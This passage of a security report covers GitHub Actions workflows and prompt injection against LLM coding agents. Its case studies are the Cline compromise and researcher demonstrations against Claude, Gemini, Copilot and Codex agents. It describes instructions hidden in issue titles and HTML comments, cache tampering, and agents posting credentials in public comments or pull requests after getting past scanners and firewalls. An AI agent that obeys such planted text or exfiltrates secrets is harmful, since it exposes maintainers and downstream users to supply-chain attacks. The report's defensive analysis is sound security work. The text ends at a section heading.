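GitHub's newest protections are policies that can restrict which triggers may run, and who may set them off, across a whole organisation (GitHub, 2026). An owner can ban `pull_request_target` once instead of checking every workflow file. The policies also have a test mode, which shows what a rule would block before it takes effect.

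The default block on `pull_request_target` is one of these policies. GitHub first planned to enforce it on 2 November 2026, but delayed it by a month and scheduled two trial periods of two hours each, so that maintainers could see which of their workflows would fail.

Another change from 2026 is meant to address a later stage of an attack, when attackers have already stolen credentials and use them to add malicious workflows. In July, GitHub (2026) began to hold suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until someone with write access approves them in a web browser, which an attacker with only a stolen token cannot do.

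### Why maintainers keep making the mistake

The flaw has lasted despite warnings. Pwn requests and other methods had been public knowledge for years when Sysdig, a security company, used them to get into dozens of open-source projects through insecure workflows. Sysdig reported the problems to the projects, which included some run by MITRE and Splunk, two organisations that work in computer security.

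Old settings partly explain why the flaw has lasted. They made the Nx attack much worse, and GitHub's 2023 statement suggests that many projects were in the same position. But a read-only token would not have protected Ultralytics from a poisoned cache. Old branches were also a cause, though GitHub has now removed it for `pull_request_target`. The role of copied examples is harder to assess. Maintainers often start from someone else's workflow file, so an unsafe one could easily spread, but neither Nx's post-mortem nor PyPI's analysis traces the flaw to a copy.

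The trigger's design is probably a bigger reason the flaw has lasted. Its name suggests a variant of `pull_request`, and the Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* calls it a trap for users who expected a safer version of that trigger. Socket describes confusion about which code is trusted. The workflow file comes from the project, but the scripts and tests it runs may come from the fork, so a maintainer who checks only the workflow file can wrongly conclude that the workflow is safe.

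Some projects also need the trigger. In 2020, GitHub presented it as a way to label pull requests and comment on them, and GitHub Security Lab said it was not meant for building or running their contents. In 2026, GitHub wrote that some workflows need to fetch a fork's code with elevated trust, and that "this is why pull_request_target was created in the first place". Its example is a test coverage report for a project whose build needs packages from a private source. The two-workflow remedy doesn't fit this case well, because the build itself needs the password for that source. Unless the project can fetch the private packages separately, the contributor's code and the password have to be on the same machine, and the project depends on someone reviewing the code before it runs.

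Other uses are unsafe even though they look harmless. Cloud Posse's *Security Update*, about workflows that build previews of the company's documentation site, warns against using the trigger to publish a contributor's content in a trusted location. It recommends the trigger only for labelling or when all the code that runs comes from a protected branch.

Removing the trigger from existing projects takes time, because someone has to find each workflow that uses it and choose a replacement. Scanners help with the search. Grafana Labs' *How to detect vulnerable GitHub Actions at scale with Zizmor* (2025) reports that the company began running Woodruff's scanner, zizmor, on all its repositories after a break-in through an insecure GitHub Action in April 2025. Choosing a replacement is slower. In November 2026, when Fiedler and Larson published their guide to banning dangerous triggers, Larson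 was still moving the last few repositories in Python's own GitHub organisation away from them.

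## What has gone wrong in workflows that use language models?

Security researchers have repeatedly shown that a stranger's text can take control of an agent in GitHub Actions. Most public cases are demonstrations, which the researchers reported to the companies concerned. The exception is an attack on Cline, a coding tool whose users received an unauthorised release in February 2026. The attacker probably got in through an agent that sorted the project's issues, although nobody has publicly confirmed this.

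### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is an open-source coding assistant built on language models. Programmers install it as an extension to an editor such as Visual Studio Code or as a command-line program from npm. The extension had about five million installations, and editors can update extensions automatically, so anyone able to publish a release could run code on many programmers' computers.

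Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* describes a workflow that Cline's maintainers added on 21 December 2025 to have an agent answer new issues. The workflow ran on the `issues` trigger, used an expression to put the issue's title into a prompt, and passed the prompt to Claude through Anthropic's Claude Code Action. By default, that action runs only when someone with write access to the repository triggers it. The maintainers turned this restriction off, which was necessary for the agent to answer the public. They also gave the agent tools to run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages, far more than it needed to sort issues. Khan later advised limiting it to reading files and using a few GitHub commands.

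The maintainers had taken one of the standard precautions, limiting the permissions of the job's GITHUB_TOKEN. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the token could write to issues but only read the rest of the repository. The only other secret the workflow gave the agent was the key used to pay for Claude. Someone looking at the workflow file alone might have concluded that an attacker could do little more than run up a bill and post spam.

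Khan, a security researcher, noticed the flaw in late December and tested it on a copy of Cline's repository, using a personal key for the model. The copy differed only in that its workflow logged more detail. In every attempt, an instruction planted in an issue title led Claude to run Khan's code.

The danger to Cline's releases came from a shared cache. GitHub gives all workflows on a project's default branch access to the same cache, including workflows that never mention caching. Another of Cline's workflows published a test version of the software every night and loaded some of its files from that cache. That workflow held the credentials for npm and two editor-extension marketplaces, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. A job that read strangers' text could therefore leave files in the cache that the publishing job would load. A year earlier, attackers had reached Ultralytics' releases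 through its build cache.

The credentials for Cline's nightly releases could also publish its ordinary releases. The two marketplaces issue tokens for a publisher, not for a single extension, and Cline used the same publisher for both versions of its extension. On npm, it used the same package for both versions of its command-line program. The workflow for ordinary releases was better protected, since it did not use the cache and a maintainer had to approve each release, but anyone with one of these tokens could bypass it and publish directly.

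### A late repair and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to Cline's security address. Khan followed up with one of Cline's developers on 8 January, its chief executive on 18 January, and the security address again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number in reply.

Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent's workflow within 30 minutes. It also stopped using caches in the workflows that publish releases and began to replace its credentials. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

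The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had replaced all its publishing credentials. It said it had also checked every release since 21 December, including 41 versions on npm, and found none that it hadn't published itself.

The audit seems to have been right, but one of the credentials was still active. Cline had deleted the wrong token when it replaced the npm token. It then checked the npm page that lists an organisation's tokens, which showed no active ones. Cline says the exposed token did not appear on that page.

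At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm for suspicious packages, detected the release 14 minutes later, judging by the time given in Likhith (2026), *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and marked version 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*. By then the unauthorised version had been live for about eight hours. PointGuard AI's *Cline CLI Supply Chain Attack Installs OpenClaw* reports around 4,000 downloads.

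Cline revoked the right token the same day. It also moved its npm releases to short-lived credentials issued through GitHub Actions. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* lists this move among the repairs made after the attack, but Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* suggests that the maintainers already had a trusted publishing process and that the attacker bypassed it with an older kind of token. If Endor Labs is right, Cline made much the same mistake as Ultralytics by leaving an old token active.

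### How the attacker got the token

Some of the story is well established. Khan's test showed that the agent would run a stranger's commands. Cline accepts that its workflow had this flaw and that the cache connected the workflow to the release credentials. It also says the attacker published version 2.3.0 with a token Cline had meant to revoke a week earlier.

It is unclear how the attacker obtained that token. Cline's post-mortem says that an attacker "could" get from the issue agent to the nightly workflow, but does not say that this attacker did. SafeDep says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Other accounts are less careful. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw that Khan had reported, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) also attributes the release to that flaw.

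Some evidence supports the stronger version. Between 31 January and 3 February, several runs of Cline's nightly workflows failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as typical of Cacheract, a publicly available cache-tampering tool that Khan had written for earlier research. Khan concluded that someone had apparently tampered with Cline's cache and may have used Cacheract. The anonymous email arrived a week later, and the attacker eventually used a token that the nightly workflow could have exposed.

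The failed runs only suggest that someone reached the cache, and they do not show how. Khan calls the issue agent "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. No public evidence proves that the same person tampered with the cache, wrote the email and published version 2.3.0. Still, someone most likely got in through the agent, because it let any GitHub user run commands next to that cache and Khan names no other way in.

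The dates also matter for the common objection that publishing security flaws tells attackers what to do. If the theft happened when the nightly runs failed, the attacker got the token a month after Khan's private report to Cline and almost a week before Khan published anything.

### How much harm the release did

In version 2.3.0, the attacker left the program itself byte-for-byte identical to the previous version but added a line to the package's settings that made npm install a second program, OpenClaw, on the same computer. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands, read files and browse the web. Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

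Most who examined the release think it did little harm. Cline says the release delivered no malicious code and never affected Cline's editor extensions, which have far more users. Endor Labs considers the overall impact low despite the number of downloads, and the official advisory rates the severity as low. SafeDep thinks the release looks like a proof of concept.

Snyk agrees that the impact was limited but is more concerned about the choice of OpenClaw. It quotes the security researcher Yuval Zacharia, who pointed out that an attacker who can send instructions to an agent like OpenClaw does not need custom malware to control the computer. No one has reported that this attacker could send such instructions. Still, the incident was more than a harmless prank, because people who installed Cline also got a powerful program they had not asked for.

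The low rating also reflects what the attacker did with the access. An attacker with the same token could have done much worse, such as using the added line to install a program that steals passwords. With a marketplace token, the attacker might have sent malicious code to millions of programmers' code editors. The anonymous emailer claimed to have a working OpenVSX token, but Cline says it successfully replaced both marketplace tokens, and its audit found no unauthorised extension.

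### PromptPwnd and Google's own repository

Cline's combination of settings was already known to be dangerous when the maintainers adopted it. In *PromptPwnd*, published earlier in December 2025, Daelman described workflows that put text from issues or pull requests into the prompt of an agent with powerful tools and credentials. Daelman works for Aikido Security, which sells code scanners. The article warned that letting anyone start Claude Code Action was "extremely dangerous", and said that in Aikido's tests it was almost always possible to make the agent leak a privileged token. This was true even when the workflow did not put the outsider's text in the prompt, because the agent could fetch the text with its tools.

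Aikido's main example was a workflow in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The workflow sorted new issues, so outsiders could write the title and body that the model read. The agent had a key for Google's models, an access token for Google's cloud services, and a GITHUB_TOKEN that could change issues and pull requests.

Google had limited its agent more strictly than Cline had. The agent could not run arbitrary shell commands, but it could print text and view, edit or comment on issues. The workflow also passed the issue's title and body through environment variables, the standard fix for expression injection. This protects only the shell, so the model could still follow instructions in the text.

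Aikido tested the workflow on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. A hidden instruction in an issue caused the agent to copy its credentials into the body of that issue. On a public repository, anyone could have read them there. The agent used only tools that Google had approved. Because it also held secrets, its seemingly harmless permission to edit issues let it publish them. Daelman says the same method could have leaked the cloud access token, which would have been more serious than leaking the other two credentials.

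Aikido reported the problem through Google's bug bounty programme for its open-source software, and Google fixed the workflow within four days. Daelman's general advice was to give agents fewer tools, keep untrusted text out of prompts where possible, treat a model's output as untrusted code, and limit what a leaked token can do.

The article also says that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies (the largest American companies by revenue), but does not name them. Daelman acknowledges that only some of the affected workflows were confirmed to be exploitable, and that for some, an attacker would already need to be a collaborator on the project. The Gemini CLI case is much better documented.

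Daelman also compared the defaults of other products. OpenAI's Codex Action, like Anthropic's, runs only for people with write access unless a maintainer changes the setting. Daelman considered it vulnerable only if the maintainer had changed that setting and also weakened a second one, which limits the agent's privileges on the runner. GitHub's AI Inference action, which mostly returns text, becomes risky if a maintainer turns on an option that gives the model access to GitHub's tools.

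### Three vendors' agents in April 2026

Daelman's findings were mostly about how projects had configured their agents. In April 2026, Aonan Guan, a security researcher, reported similar problems in ready-made agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Guan found the first alone, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) explains that the attacker's text enters through GitHub and the stolen credentials leave through it too. The attacker needs no outside server, so monitoring only for connections to unfamiliar websites would not detect the theft.

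Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, an agent that looks for security flaws in pull requests, placed the pull request's title directly in its prompt. It also ran Claude without restricting its tools and passed it all the job's environment variables, including the credentials. In Guan's demonstration, a crafted title made the agent collect the model key and the GITHUB_TOKEN and report them as a "security finding" in a public comment. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, where a maintainer is less likely to notice them.

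Outsiders can use this attack only where maintainers have given secrets to workflows that run on pull requests from forks, for instance by using `pull_request_target`. Guan says such repositories exist but does not count them.

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 (critical) and paid Guan a $100 reward. It said that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and added security advice to the documentation. It also blocked the command that had exposed the credentials. Guan objects that other commands can reveal the same information, and that Anthropic should have allowed only the few tools a reviewer needs. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* adds that Guan did not attempt a full attack on the repaired version. Guan's criticism is convincing, but nobody in this case showed that the repaired agent would still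 leak its credentials.

Google's agent was Gemini CLI Action, which puts the titles, bodies and comments of issues into its prompt. The researchers wrote an issue and a series of comments that got around the model's safeguards, and the agent posted its own model key in a public comment. Google paid $1,337. According to SecurityWeek, Google responded by adding more warnings to the agent's standing instructions but left its tools unchanged. The warnings may have made the model harder to manipulate, but an attacker who succeeded could still make the agent do as much as before.

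The GitHub case is the most revealing because GitHub had built several defences outside the model. When someone assigns an issue to Copilot's coding agent, the agent opens a pull request with a solution. An attacker could hide instructions for the agent in an HTML comment within an issue. The attack was not fully automatic, because a maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot, but the maintainer would have seen only an ordinary request.

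GitHub removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell commands, scanned the agent's changes for secrets before publishing them, and blocked connections to most websites. Guan got past all three defenses and recovered four credentials. Other programs on the same machine still held the credentials, and the agent's shell could read them there. The scanner looked for tokens only in their usual form, so it missed them in another form. The firewall had to let the agent reach GitHub, so the agent could publish the stolen credentials in its own pull request.

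GitHub at first closed the report, saying that the problem was already known and posed no significant risk. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had designed the filter to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500. It called the problem an architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to further restrict access to the credentials.

Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three companies had published a security advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the standard public list of software flaws. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly still on a vulnerable version because their workflows specified it. Without an advisory, those users had little reason to update. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* makes the same complaint. Both articles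 name Microsoft because it owns GitHub.

Guan thinks better prompt filtering will not solve the problem, because an agent has to read issues and pull requests to do its job. Guan recommends treating an agent like a new employee and giving it only the tools and secrets its task requires. For example, an agent that summarises issues does not need a token that can change the repository.

### The vendors' own repositories in August 2026

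Elad Meged of Novee Security tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in each company's own repository. Meged used the default configuration to rule out the possibility that a project's changes to the settings were partly to blame for any problems. Meged first disclosed the results in late July and presented them in full at the Black Hat security conference in August. Witts (2026) reports on them in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*.

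Meged found the same general mistake in all three products. One part of the software classified something as safe, and another part later relied on that result while holding more authority than the first part had accounted for.

Anthropic's Claude Code Action had 23 checks meant to catch dangerous commands. The checks approved one command because part of it looked like harmless text, but the program that received the text treated it as the location of another program to run. In response, Anthropic removed the agent's shell access. Meged then found that the agent could still leak secrets through commands that the software approved automatically because they only read data. After Anthropic fixed that too, Meged got secrets out through requests to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports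 that Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned a CVE.

Google's Gemini CLI removed credentials from the environment in which the agent ran commands, but the program that had started the agent still held them, and the agent could read them from there. GitHub's Copilot had failed in nearly the same way in April. Its developers had also removed secrets from the agent's environment but left them elsewhere on a machine that the agent could search. Google gave the Gemini CLI flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and redesigned how the tool decides what to trust.

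OpenAI's problem was in a workflow that looked for duplicate issues in the repository of its Codex agent. The workflow ran Codex twice in the same folder, and the second run had more authority than the first. A malicious issue could lead the first run to write a file of instructions, which the second run would then load as if OpenAI's developers had written it. Separating the runs should have protected the second one, but they shared a folder, just as Cline's issue agent and nightly release shared a cache. OpenAI fixed the workflow by splitting it into isolated jobs.

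Witts reports that the companies have patched all these flaws. According to eSecurity Planet, other organisations could have inherited the same weaknesses because the vendors shipped their customers similar default configurations.

Researchers have also questioned how much authority these products give an agent. GMO Flatt Security points out that Claude Code Action uses a token with powerful permissions, belonging to Anthropic's GitHub app, unless a maintainer supplies a different one. A maintainer who has restricted the GITHUB_TOKEN may therefore not have restricted the token the agent uses. GitHub's newer Agentic Workflows have tighter defaults, but Levi's *GitLost* describes how a public issue could make an agent there reveal data from an organisation's private repositories.

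### The cases side by side

Only the Cline case involved an unauthorised release to real users. The others are researchers' demonstrations.

| Case | Reported by | What outsiders could write | What the agent could use | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, December 2025 to February 2026 | Khan | Issue title | Shell, model key, token for issues, shared cache | Unauthorised release with about 4,000 downloads; route inferred | Agent and release caches removed; credentials replaced, one of them late |
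| Gemini CLI repository, December 2025 | Daelman | Issue title and body | Issue-editing tools, model key, cloud token, GITHUB_TOKEN | Test credentials copied into an issue | Workflow repaired within four days |
| Claude Code Security Review, April 2026 | Guan | Pull request title | Shell, model key, GITHUB_TOKEN | Credentials posted in a comment and the log | One command blocked; documentation updated |
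| Gemini CLI Action, April 2026 | Guan, Liu and Zhong | Issue text and comments | Tools for issues, model key | Model key posted in a comment | More warnings in the agent's instructions |
| GitHub Copilot agent, April 2026 | Guan, Liu and Zhong | Hidden text in an issue | Shell and four credentials | Credentials published in a pull request | GitHub exploring further restrictions |
| Claude Code Action, August 2026 | Meged | Issue text | Approved commands, GitHub and Anthropic credentials | Code run and secrets taken | Several successive patches |
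| Gemini CLI, August 2026 | Meged | Issue text | Commands on a machine that held secrets | Secrets exposed | Trust model redesigned |
| Codex repository, August 2026 | Meged | Issue text | Folder shared with a more privileged run | Planted instructions loaded as trusted | Isolated jobs |

Several of the companies that published these reports sell security products. Aikido recommends its own scanner in its article, SafeDep says its software flagged the Cline release, and Snyk has a business partnership with Cline. Such companies benefit when a flaw seems new and widespread, so Aikido's statement about unnamed Fortune 500 companies deserves more caution than its account of the Gemini CLI flaw, which Google fixed. Cline's post-mortem has the opposite bias, because Cline benefits if the harm seems small. However, SafeDep did its own file comparison of the unauthorised release and found the same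 single change that Cline reported.

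## Is prompt injection the same kind of flaw as script injection?

Cline's issue sorter and the title check in GitHub's documentation both put a stranger's title in the same text as the maintainer's instructions. An agent read that text in Cline's sorter and a shell read it in GitHub's example, and both could act with the job's permissions.

Script injection and prompt injection are alike in where the text comes from and whose authority it can use, but they differ in how the text is interpreted. The similarities may lead people who have spent years fixing script injection to expect a similar fix for prompt injection.

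| | Script injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Fields that outsiders can write, such as issue titles and branch names | The same fields, plus anything else the agent reads, such as files and web pages |
| What interprets it | A shell, which follows a fixed grammar | A language model, which predicts how the text is likely to continue |
| What marks data off from instructions | The grammar, if the value stays outside the script | Labels and formatting, which the model usually respects |
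| Whose authority is used | The job's | The job's, as far as the agent's tools can reach |
| Does a complete repair exist? | Yes, for each script | None known inside the model |

### A place where text can't become code

The fix for expression injection works because a shell's grammar separates a variable's value from a script's commands. Even if the title contained an entire program, the shell would treat it as a string.

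Databases have a similar safe place for untrusted values. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the query with a placeholder and supplies the value separately, so the database never parses the value as part of the query.

A language model has no separate place for untrusted text. Software converts the whole prompt into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A maintainer's request to label an issue and the text of the issue both affect every prediction.

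Companies train chat models on prompts in which special tokens separate the developer's instructions from other material, and ordinary code can stop outsiders from forging those tokens. But the tokens work only because the model has learned to treat the parts differently. No rule in the software prevents the other material from changing the model's behaviour.

### The British government's warning

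The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, warned about this comparison in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous because it can lead people to rely on the wrong defences. David C had noticed that many security professionals with web application experience misunderstood prompt injection in this way.

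The essay argues that a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, only a "next token" to predict. Training, markers and detectors are all attempts to add that distinction. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to make attacks less likely and less harmful instead of waiting for a fix.

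According to the essay, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to get better defaults. David C fears that language models could cause a similar wave of attacks, and this time developers have no equivalent of the parameterised query.

A model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, so nothing guarantees that it will keep them apart, but that doesn't mean it must fail often. People also read instructions and other text with the same eyes, and a clerk who opens a letter demanding money usually doesn't pay. A model might learn the distinction well enough for many purposes, so its failure rate has to be measured.

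### Why an environment variable doesn't protect the model

When a workflow passes an issue's title to an agent through an environment variable, the shell can't run the title as a command. But the program that runs the agent may read the variable and put the title in the prompt, or the agent may print the variable with one of its tools. Either way, the model receives the same text that an expression would have inserted. This is why the environment variables in Google's Gemini CLI workflow did not stop Aikido's test attack.

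Maintainers still need to pass the title through an environment variable wherever a shell script handles it. Otherwise, an outsider might be able to run a command before the model reads anything.

Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's words out of the maintainer's instructions, which may make an attack harder. But the model still has to read the issue, and Aikido found that agents could leak tokens after fetching the text themselves. The suggestion makes more sense alongside the other precautions Wang and colleagues recommend, such as fewer permissions and strict checks on the model's output.

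### Syntax and meaning

Wang and colleagues describe script injection as syntactic control and prompt injection as semantic influence. An outsider attacking a script needs characters that the shell will parse as a command, and one misplaced quotation mark can make the attempt fail. An attack on a model can be an ordinary, correctly punctuated sentence, as long as its meaning changes what the model does.

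Filters are therefore much less useful against prompt injection. A programmer can list the characters that are special to a shell, but not every sentence that might influence a model. David C advises developers to be wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase.

Another common precaution is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injection attempts. Wang and colleagues don't count this as a safeguard, though they found that many vulnerable workflows relied on it. The warning is part of the same text as the attack, and the same model has to interpret both.

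A prompt injection can also succeed without any of the attacker's words appearing in the model's answer. For example, text in an issue could cause a model to label spam as an urgent security problem. A check for shell characters would not catch this, because the answer is an ordinary label.

### What a public competition found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often skilled people could make agents follow planted instructions. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, helped by AI companies and by government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

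The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, 15 of them involving coding agents. In each one, an agent had an ordinary task, such as reviewing a pull request, and the participant could write one piece of the material it would read. In the coding scenarios, this might be a comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. To succeed, the participant usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action without revealing it in its final reply.

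The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate was 2.51% against coding agents and 4.82% against agents that used other kinds of tools. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the main results.

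These rates are lower because an attack also had to be hidden to count as a success. Counting all attempts in which the model took the harmful action, hidden or not, the rate was about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly twice its official rate, and between 1% and 3% for Opus 4.5. These higher figures may be more relevant to GitHub Actions. An attacker may not care whether the agent's final reply reveals the attack, because the credentials could be stolen before a maintainer reads it.

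On the other hand, participants had advantages that attackers often lack. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But an attacker targeting a public repository has some of the same advantages, because anyone can read the workflow file, which often contains the maintainer's prompt and the list of tools the agent may use.

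In the competition, a model's general ability was only weakly linked to its resistance to prompt injection, which seemed to depend more on how its developer had trained it. The researchers also tried the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 against other models, and between 44% and 81% of them succeeded, depending on the model. One set of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

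Attacks on models are also less repeatable than attacks on scripts. A title that breaks out of a script does so every time, but some attacks that worked in the competition failed when the researchers tried them again on the same model. So if a known attack fails when a maintainer tests a workflow, the maintainer can't conclude that the workflow is safe.

### Newer models and detectors

Success rates have fallen since the competition, at least for known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, includes results from a test that Gray Swan built from attacks in its competitions. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. In the coding scenarios alone, the chance with 15 attempts was 0.3%. Across the whole test, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 9.2% chance against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from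 another company, and a chance between 24% and 53% against most others.

Fable 5.1's coding score partly reflects the performance of an older model, Opus 4.8, because a filter for dangerous requests passed about half of the coding runs to it, though the two models resisted attacks about equally well over the whole test. Anthropic has since released a successor, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

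Results like these have encouraged some optimism. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's scenarios for agents that use a web browser. It also reports that attacks on Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts. In the later report on Fable 5.1, that rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Other details of the test may have changed too, but the score clearly depends on which attacks the testers include.

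Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give "a false sense of security". It also reports tests with an attacker that learns. Gray Swan trained an attack program on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Anthropic ran the test with and without detectors that check the material tools return for planted instructions before the model acts on it. The results below are for models that reasoned at length before acting.

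| Model | Successful attempts, no detectors | Scenarios breached, no detectors | Successful attempts, with detectors | Scenarios breached, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The detectors cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in nearly half the scenarios. Fable 5.1 also did much worse than Opus 5 on this test after beating it on the fixed test, so a maintainer choosing between the two models would reach opposite conclusions depending on the test.

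The improvement seems to be continuing in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work. That matters for GitHub Actions because a project may not want to pay for the most expensive model to label every issue.

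### Why a low rate is not a repair

If each attempt to manipulate an agent has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If a better model cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts again has about a 63% chance.

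Real attempts are not independent, which usually helps the defender. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten and more than 99% with 100.

One likely reason is that an average combines easy targets with hard ones. In the coding test of Fable 5.1 with detectors, almost every scenario would have been breached if each attempt had independently succeeded at the average rate, but 22 of the 40 withstood all 200 attempts. Some workflows may therefore resist attacks for a long time while others are breached quickly, and a maintainer can't tell from the average which kind they have.

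The success rate of prompt injection also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's safeguards reduced that chance to 57.1%.

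On GitHub, injection attempts take almost no effort, and an attacker can spread them over many projects, as in the September 2026 campaign. The attacker doesn't need to keep trying one project if thousands of others run similar agents.

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. David C likewise recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks. These are good reasons to keep logs, but both points are weaker for public repositories. An attacker can read much of the target's setup in the workflow file, and can practise on a private copy, as Khan did when testing Cline's workflow, where the maintainers would not see the failed attempts.

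Lowering the rate of successful attacks is still useful because it stops careless attackers and forces others to spend more effort, and for some tasks the remaining risk is acceptable. David C suggests judging that risk by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. David C also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

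By this standard, a model that can only choose labels for issues is a reasonable risk even if strangers sometimes fool it, because a maintainer can correct a wrong label in seconds. Cline's agent was too risky because a single successful injection could put the project's publishing credentials within an attacker's reach.

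## How common is the new flaw, and can the older scanners find it?

The flaws in Cline's and Google's workflows became public because researchers examined those projects closely, so they don't show how many other projects have made the same mistake. To find out, Wang and colleagues built a scanner called TaintAWI and ran it on the 13,392 workflows they had collected. They concluded that 496 of them, about one in 27, let an outsider's text reach a model and influence what the workflow does. None of the four other scanners they tried found more than 78 of the 496.

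### Two paths through OpenAI's issue labeller

Wang and colleagues divide the flaw into two patterns. In Prompt-to-Agent, untrusted text reaches an agent's prompt and can affect how the agent uses its tools. In Prompt-to-Script, untrusted text influences a model's output, and a later script acts on that output. The second pattern can occur without an agent, even if the model can only return text, because the script has permission to make changes.

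OpenAI's workflow for labelling issues in its Codex repository contains both patterns. (Meged attacked a different workflow there, which looks for duplicates.) The labelling workflow puts a new issue's title and body into Codex's prompt. It also lets anyone start the agent, by changing the setting that normally limits Codex Action to people with write access. A stranger's text can reach an agent that has tools, so this path is Prompt-to-Agent.

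The path through Codex's answer is Prompt-to-Script. A second job receives the answer in an environment variable, extracts the labels and runs a GitHub command to apply each one. Using a variable keeps the shell from running the answer as code, but the answer still determines which labels the command applies.

In the paper's simplified version, an attack on the second path would do little harm, because GitHub supplies the issue's number and a manipulated answer could only put the wrong labels on the stranger's own issue. Google's official example workflow for its Gemini CLI Action, however, sorted issues in batches, and the model's answer specified both the labels and the number of the issue to put them on. The workflow checked the labels but not whether the number belonged to the batch. Text in one issue could therefore lead the script to relabel a different issue or a pull request. Google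 corrected the example after the researchers reported it.

### Following a stranger's text through a model

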